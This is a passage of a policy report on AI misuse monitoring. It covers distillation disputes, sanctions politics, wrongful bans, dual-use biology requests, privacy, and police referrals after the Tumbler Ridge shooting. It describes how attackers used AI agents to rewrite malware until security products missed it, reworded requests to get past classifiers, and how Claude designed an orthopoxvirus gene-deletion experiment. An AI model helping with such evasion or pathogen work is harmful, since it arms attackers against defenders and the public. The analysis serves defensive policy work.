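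The formula for a banned group's access, T / (T + d), shows how much this could matter if T is the time before security products recognise a new version and d is the time the group needs to replace it. If both take 14 days, the group has working malware half the time. If its agents cut the rebuilding to half a day, that rises to about 97%. These figures are invented, because Anthropic does not report how long each rebuild took or how often it succeeded. It claims only that, "at least in theory", such groups can now adapt faster than defenders can produce new detections. Its warning also concerns static detections, which recognise known features of a file. Rewritten malware still has to copy mailboxes or steal passwords, and defenders can look for that behaviour.

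GTG-20006 was responding to security products on its victims' computers, not to account bans, so the case does not show that bans lead attackers to automate their work. Because the group's agents relied on Claude, a ban could even stop the group from adapting, at least until it moved its system to another model. That might not take long, since Anthropic notes that public hacking frameworks such as PentAGI provide much of the same automation.

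An attacker could use a similar loop against a developer's classifier by rewording a request until it gets through. But while people can often test malware against antivirus software privately, tests against a hosted model have to run on the developer's systems, where every attempt leaves a record.

Technical escalation can also favour the defender. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Zhipu planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. This claim comes from a single unnamed source, and new US restrictions on computing power threatened to delay the model further. Still, it suggests that a developer can make copying harder over time, even for a well-funded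 copier that keeps changing its methods. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, expects the safeguards to affect updates to existing models first. He explains that copied answers matter most in the later stages of training, while new flagship models depend more on computing power.

### The political cost of punishment

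Governments get involved mainly when they consider penalties. In June 2026, Reuters reported that the United States had held off adding DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List (*US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek*, The Straits Times, 2026). A committee of officials had approved adding DeepSeek, CXMT and others in 2025, but the Commerce Department had not published the listings. Unnamed sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible, feared escalating tensions with Beijing. The department did not directly explain the delay.

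DeepSeek's planned listing was probably not a penalty for copying Claude, because the committee approved it before Anthropic made its accusation public. A US official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and trying to get restricted chips through shell companies. If the US government hesitated over those allegations, it might hesitate even more over distillation, whose harm is harder to measure.

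Officials had reason to expect retaliation. Later that month, China banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to ten American organisations, including drone makers and two rare-earth companies. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) attributes the ban to Washington's decision to add more Chinese firms to a list of companies linked to the Chinese military. The dispute was not about distillation, but it shows how quickly a listing can bring a matching response.

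China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles, drones and electronics. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes this as the main constraint on US policy and notes that, by September, the administration had also not imposed sanctions over distillation. Suppose blacklisting a laboratory would save American companies $200 million but carried a 10% chance of a rare-earth cutoff costing $5 billion. The expected cost of retaliation would be $500 million, so the government might not act even if it were certain the laboratory was guilty.

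Withholding punishment also makes later threats less credible. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale copying. A laboratory that had read about the withheld blacklisting a month earlier had reason to doubt him. In the attacker's rule, the expected penalty falls when governments repeatedly threaten punishment and then put other interests first.

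Chinese officials have mostly answered accusations with denials and reserved their threats for penalties. When the White House accused Moonshot in July of copying Fable, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to "self-reliance" (Gokce, *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*, 2026). On 8 September, three US security agencies, including the FBI, named six Chinese companies in a public advisory on distillation. The Commerce Ministry called the claims baseless. It also accused Washington of double standards, on the grounds that American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models (The National Law Review, *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*, 2026). The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" only if the United States used distillation as a pretext for action against Chinese AI companies (Xinhua,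 *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

The accused companies have generally said less. Moonshot denied that distillation explained the improvements in its Kimi K3 model and attributed them to changes in the model's design. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported Anthropic's June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who accused American companies of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well.

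The United States sometimes accepts the risk of retaliation. On 16 November, it announced new limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad. China promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*), and the rule took effect three days later. On 23 November, the Commerce Department added seven companies to the Entity List, the first additions since October 2025. They included a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which called its listing a mistake (Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*). The department acted because it feared the companies would divert chips to unauthorised users, not because of copying (Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*).

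The risk of political escalation is a stronger argument against punishment than against continuous disruption. Uren thinks direct action against named companies is a more promising deterrent than disrupting the whole resale market, but that the trade relationship makes such action unlikely. Anthropic can ban Alibaba's accounts without needing officials to weigh the ban against trade concerns such as rare earths and tariffs.

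### Public exposure or a quiet ban

After banning a group, a developer can keep quiet or publish what it found. Anthropic publishes because it considers disclosure a responsibility and hopes to help other developers recognise similar activity and show governments how threats are changing. A ban doesn't help victims whose computers already contain the group's malware, but Anthropic's report on GTG-20006 names the malware that group used, so security staff at a ministry or drone company can look for signs of it on their networks.

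Attackers can also learn from published reports what gave them away. An operator whose account stops working without explanation can't tell whether the cause was a payment card, a proxy server or the wording of a request. Anthropic's report on one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate lists several mistakes, including an exposed server address and a proxy with its login details written into the code, and other criminals could use that list to avoid the same mistakes. GTG-20006 probably learned less about its malware from Anthropic's report, since its agents were already checking which tools security products could detect.

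Whether publishing a report on a group is worthwhile depends partly on how many other defenders can use it. Suppose a report helps four other developers find the group in 20 days instead of 60, but teaches the group enough to evade the original developer for an extra 20 days. The group loses a total of 160 days of access to the other developers' models and gains 20 days with the original developer's. If the group uses only one company's model, publication brings none of that benefit, although it may still help the group's victims.

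A developer can reduce the risk by sharing technical details privately with other laboratories and the authorities, or by waiting to publish until its classifiers detect the method. It can also describe a technique without naming the people behind it. For a small fraud group with disposable accounts, the technique is usually the useful information.

Publicly naming a suspected culprit matters more when it is a state or a large company. A government can ignore a quiet ban more easily than a public accusation, which puts pressure on it to reply. It also matters who makes the accusation. The Chinese Commerce Ministry complained that security agencies were using state power to protect private companies, an objection it could not make as easily to a company's own report.

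But a government needs evidence before it can apply the kind of pressure that preceded the fall in Chinese cyber theft. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators. The regulators defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but they made no commitments. This was a small result, but a quiet ban would not have put distillation on the agenda.

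Publicly blaming someone for misuse calls for stronger evidence than banning them does. A developer that bans the wrong customer can restore the account and apologise, but if it wrongly accuses a foreign company or government, a retraction may come too late to prevent retaliation.

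## What monitoring costs users and developers

A developer can restore an account it banned by mistake, but the user will have lost access in the meantime, perhaps in the middle of a project. Monitoring also reduces people's privacy, excludes others because of where they live or work, and requires staff and computing. Most of the people affected have done nothing wrong.

### Wrongful bans and refusals

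Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it reverses. The figures appear in *Platform Security* (2025) and in the 2025 and 2026 editions of *Anthropic's Transparency Hub*.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
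| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic reversed about one ban for every 850 it imposed, but its error rate could be much higher. Resellers with thousands of spare accounts have little reason to appeal, and some honest users don't try. If only one in five wrongly banned users appealed and Anthropic accepted half of those appeals, the 1,700 reversals would mean 17,000 wrongful bans, or about 1.2% of the total. Anthropic's totals also cover every kind of rule-breaking, so outsiders can't tell how often it wrongly suspects someone of a particular offense, such as hacking. A developer could measure its errors by asking independent reviewers to re-examine a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed.

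OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists counts of government data requests and child-safety reports, but no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI reports separately on its European services under the EU's Digital Services Act.

A refusal harms a user less than a ban, and Anthropic's newer classifiers flag few requests. The harm is greater when users don't know what has happened, because someone unaware of a downgrade may rely on a worse answer and has no reason to challenge it. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company promised in June to tell people when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns.

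OpenAI has accepted that a simple rule will mean refusing some legitimate questions. In October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers got them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, even when the information is available elsewhere online. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to guess who is asking, but a historian studying school shootings gets the same reduced answer as someone who wants to imitate one.

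### Biology that could serve medicine or weapons

The drawbacks of both strict and lenient safeguards are easiest to see in biology. Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox, have roughly 200 genes, and many of them disable the host's immune defences. The customer who drafted a grant application through a proxy reseller proposed to find the genes that shut down one of those defences, then confirm in mice that deleting such a gene weakened the virus.

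Researchers could use that knowledge to make a weakened virus for a vaccine. Anthropic says the same knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve the gene's effect, strengthen it or transfer it to another virus. Claude Opus 5 supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the dosing. The classifiers did not block the work because it was explicitly aimed at weakening the virus.

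The venom researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom molecules from several groups of animals, then a system for generating improved versions. The stated aim was to develop new painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the atlas also covered molecules that could cause paralysis. Medicine and weapons have overlapped before with botulinum toxin, which several countries pursued as a weapon and doctors now use in tiny doses to treat migraines.

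A researcher redesigned a range of toxins for a national research programme, mostly with medical aims. The researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in quarterly progress reports. The vagueness might have hidden a weapons project or protected unpublished results.

Anthropic designed the classifier to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons, but these users were experts working on new compounds. Their requests did not reveal what they or their sponsors would do with the results. Even an honest answer about purpose might have been wrong. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

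Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse. Anthropic does not give the exact split, but if 30 were ordinary, banning all 35 would have stopped six ordinary projects for each worrying one, even though the search covered only institutions Anthropic already distrusted.

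Anthropic concludes that in such fields "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". A classifier strict enough to block the orthopoxvirus application would also block people designing vaccines. Anthropic therefore wants evidence from outside the conversation, such as who the user is and where they work, and thinks trusted access is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities.

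Its own cases show the limits of vetting users by their institution. All five of its biology cases involved working scientists, and the bird flu researcher worked in a credible institutional setting. An affiliation shows that someone is accountable to an employer, but the employer may be the problem. A trusted access program would have to check the project as well as the person, and keep checking after granting access.

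Giving fuller access only to people with verified credentials would also exclude well-intentioned people whose credentials are hard to check. A retired virologist, the founder of a two-person biotechnology company or a scientist at a little-known university might be limited to the public model. Anthropic's Fable 5 restricts a wide range of biology questions that could serve either beneficial or harmful purposes. The disadvantage would grow as models improved, because competitors at recognised institutions would get more and more help.

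Suppose 1,000 such researchers each lose 20 hours of work a year because they are excluded. At $50 an hour, the loss is $1 million a year. If admitting them would raise the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in 10,000, the expected damage would also be $1 million a year. The decision therefore depends on a tiny probability that nobody can measure well. A developer could reduce the loss from exclusion by accepting a reference from an established scientist or having an expert review individual projects.

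### Identity checks and exclusion by country

Identity checks affect ordinary users too. *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes a plan to ask users for photo identification and a selfie from 8 July if Anthropic suspects abuse or thinks they are underage. Anthropic's help page, as copied in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026), says the checks are meant to prevent abuse, enforce the company's policies and meet its legal obligations.

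An honest user who passes an identity check still has to trust another company with a copy of their passport. People without suitable documents can't pass at all, and a dissident or someone hiding from a violent partner may not want to try. Resellers can pay real people to take the checks for them.

Excluding users by country is a blunter measure. The venom and toxin researchers lost their accounts for evading Anthropic's regional restrictions, so the company never had to decide whether their research was dangerous. The same restrictions also exclude doctors and students in those countries who have no connection to the government.

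Governments can extend such exclusions quickly. In June 2026, the Trump administration declared Anthropic's most advanced models a security risk and banned access for everyone outside the United States, according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026). Excluding a whole country means the developer doesn't have to investigate individuals there, but people with money and determination are the most likely to regain access through a reseller.

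### Privacy and stored conversations

To find misuse, a developer has to examine conversations that users may regard as private. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that analyse what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then review flagged conversations in context, along with relevant patterns in the user's earlier activity. Because misuse is rare, most flagged users are likely to be innocent, and some will have been writing about an illness, a marriage or a legal problem.

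Monitoring can also reach people who never chose the developer's service. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had fed their own users' conversations into Claude to collect its answers for training. The sessions contained names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people, writing in at least a dozen languages. Anthropic reported this as a breach of those people's privacy by the three companies, but discovering it meant that Anthropic had also examined those people's data.

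Zero data retention protects customers from this kind of exposure. A hospital or law firm may need it because the provider can't leak, misuse or hand over records it doesn't have. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but the provider loses the history it needs to connect requests or investigate a suspicion later. The virologists' platform relied on zero data retention to hide its content. Anthropic now considers some retention necessary to offer help with advanced biology safely.

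How long a provider keeps its records also affects what misuse it can detect. Suppose an attacker makes one suspicious request every ten days, and investigators need to see five together to recognise the plan. If the provider deletes everything after 30 days, investigators will never see more than about three at once. Keeping records for 60 days would be enough, but would also double the amount of innocent conversation in storage.

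A developer could store less data by deleting ordinary conversations quickly and keeping only flagged ones, or by keeping suspicion scores and hashes without the text. With only scores and hashes, investigators could see that several accounts had behaved similarly but might not be able to tell why. An accused user would also have trouble proving the scores wrong, because the conversation would be gone.

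Governments may ask for any data a developer keeps. OpenAI received 309 government requests for user data in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 209. In the first half of 2026 it received 794, more than two and a half times as many. That is still a small number for a company with hundreds of millions of users, and the increase alone doesn't show that governments were abusing their powers.

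Civil-liberties groups object to keeping such records at all. In November 2026, more than 20 organisations, including Amnesty International, asked Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, to intervene over a bill to expand police access to digital information. The bill would make electronic service providers keep more metadata, which is information about communications rather than their content. In The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026), Matt Hatfield of the campaign group OpenMedia compares this to a "filing cabinet" on millions of people suspected of no crime. The government says that police need quicker access to fight crimes such as extortion, and that the bill balances safety and privacy. The groups are objecting to compulsory records, but police could also request similar records that a developer keeps voluntarily.

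In joint comments to the US AI Safety Institute, two American non-profits, CDT and Data & Society, warned that safeguards against misuse can harm groups that already face discrimination. They noted that automated filters often remove a disproportionate share of images of LGBTQ+ people. They asked the institute to cover more misuse, including deliberate discrimination, but also wanted developers to consult public health experts, social scientists and affected communities, and to explain how they decide which risks are acceptable.

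OpenAI replies that it limits reviewers' access to user data, requires them to keep it confidential, takes advice from civil-liberties experts and lets people appeal. These measures reduce the risk of leaks and mistakes, but they don't fully answer the complaint about who decides, because OpenAI still chooses the experts, writes the rules and judges the appeals.

### Telling the police

A ban affects only a user's relationship with a company, while a report to the police can bring armed officers to their door. The most important case so far is the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

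In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who over several days had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, according to 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026), a Hungarian summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Some thought the messages might point to real violence and urged managers to alert the Canadian authorities. The managers decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

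On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people: her mother and stepbrother at home, then a teaching assistant and five students, aged 12 and 13, at the local school. She also killed herself. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* gives OpenAI's explanation for not alerting police before the shooting. OpenAI said it reported users only when it saw an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it had found no credible or imminent planning. It said it also weighed privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit could cause a person and their family. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

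The ban had not kept the attacker off ChatGPT. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, disclosed in a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February that the attacker had a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who returned, but found this account only after the attacker's name became public.

O'Leary also described looser rules for contacting the police, which OpenAI had begun developing several months earlier. Users no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time before the company could treat a threat as imminent, and mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of its automated thresholds.

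Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out these promises, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police (quoted in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*).

It's uncertain whether a report would have prevented the attack. Police already knew Van Rootselaar, had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A warning from OpenAI might have made them take the danger more seriously, or might have led only to one more visit eight months before the shooting. In the opinion article *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, cybersecurity expert Bruno (2026) cautions against assuming that one report would certainly have stopped the attack.

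A lower threshold would also catch many more people who were never going to hurt anyone. Suppose a strict rule produces 200 police reports a year, 20 of them about real plans, while a looser one produces 2,000, of which 30 are about real plans. The looser rule would catch ten more real plans, but it would also report 1,790 more harmless people, or 179 for each extra plan. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often a police visit prevents violence and how much it harms an innocent person. Some people in distress might also stop confiding in a chatbot if they thought doing so could bring the police, and OpenAI would lose the chance to direct them to help.

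OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and says these reports are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries received the reports, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Without that information, outsiders can't judge whether 200 is too many or too few.

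In one case that OpenAI cited, Brazilian authorities arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The report may have saved the boy's life, or it may have put an innocent man in custody, and a court needs the whole conversation to decide which.

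OpenAI's staff make the initial decision, and its April 2026 account of the process describes appeals against bans but not against police reports. Anthropic may also have wide discretion. The personal blog post about its identity checks claims that the company can now give the police a user's data on a "good faith belief", without a formal legal demand. That would be an important change, but a personal blog post is weak evidence for it.

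OpenAI reports child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house that reviews reports and sends them to the police. A similar body for threats of violence could apply one threshold to all developers and record how often their warnings proved correct. It would need to work quickly, because an extra day of review could be too long in an emergency.

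Outside oversight is growing, mainly through courts and legislation. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April 2026, and survivors filed 30 more in early September, according to The New York Times (2026). British Columbia sued later that month, alleging that the company should have warned the police. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI was responsible. If the company has to pay when it fails to report an attacker, but not when it causes a needless police visit, it will have a financial reason to report too many people.

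Canada's proposed Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful output and to have procedures for conversations about self-harm or violence. The bill was not yet law in late September, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general wants to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable, but Robert Diab, a law professor, thinks existing offences and the bill would be enough.

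Bruno welcomes the bill's proposed commission to oversee companies' safety measures. He argues that reporting every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police, while a secret threshold for reporting prevents the public from knowing whether the system works. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing figures on bans or on reports by country.

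### Staff and computing

Human review is probably the hardest part of monitoring to make cheaper. Anthropic has greatly reduced the computing power its classifiers need, but people still have to read appeals and investigate difficult cases. If each of the 52,000 appeals it received in the second half of 2025 took 15 minutes to review, the work would have occupied about 13 people full time.

Reports to the police take longer. If each of the dozen employees who discussed the Tumbler Ridge account spent two hours on it, that one decision took three working days of staff time. At the same rate, 200 reports in a quarter would occupy about ten people full-time, not counting the cases that OpenAI examined but did not report. These costs are small for a company with billions in revenue, but could be heavy for a small developer that has to cover many languages and areas of harm.

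Developers may also lose business. A customer who needs zero data retention can choose a competitor that offers it, and a biologist tired of refusals can switch to a more permissive model. If only one company monitors carefully, some of its honest customers may leave along with the people it wants to exclude. A rule covering all developers would reduce that disadvantage.

### What waiting costs

When a developer acts only after incidents, more of the harm falls on people who may never have used its model. In one break-in, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. They posted the data on a public website to press the company for a ransom. In another case, AI personas on a Chinese studio's dating apps talked to at least 25,000 people in two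 weeks.

Both monitoring and data theft can harm privacy. Monitoring lets a limited number of employees read some private conversations, while a theft can give criminals far more private information, and nobody can make a published identity number secret again. But monitoring affects every user every day, and its only benefit is the harm it prevents. Anthropic was already monitoring Claude when these crimes took place.

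Anthropic's case from Mali shows how much privacy can depend on acting early. A single subscriber, probably a consultant working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. At the subscriber's request, the part that wrote a dossier on any phone number did not check for a court order by default. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's help with the software, but the surveillance stayed in place because the intelligence service was already running the system on its own computers with local AI models.
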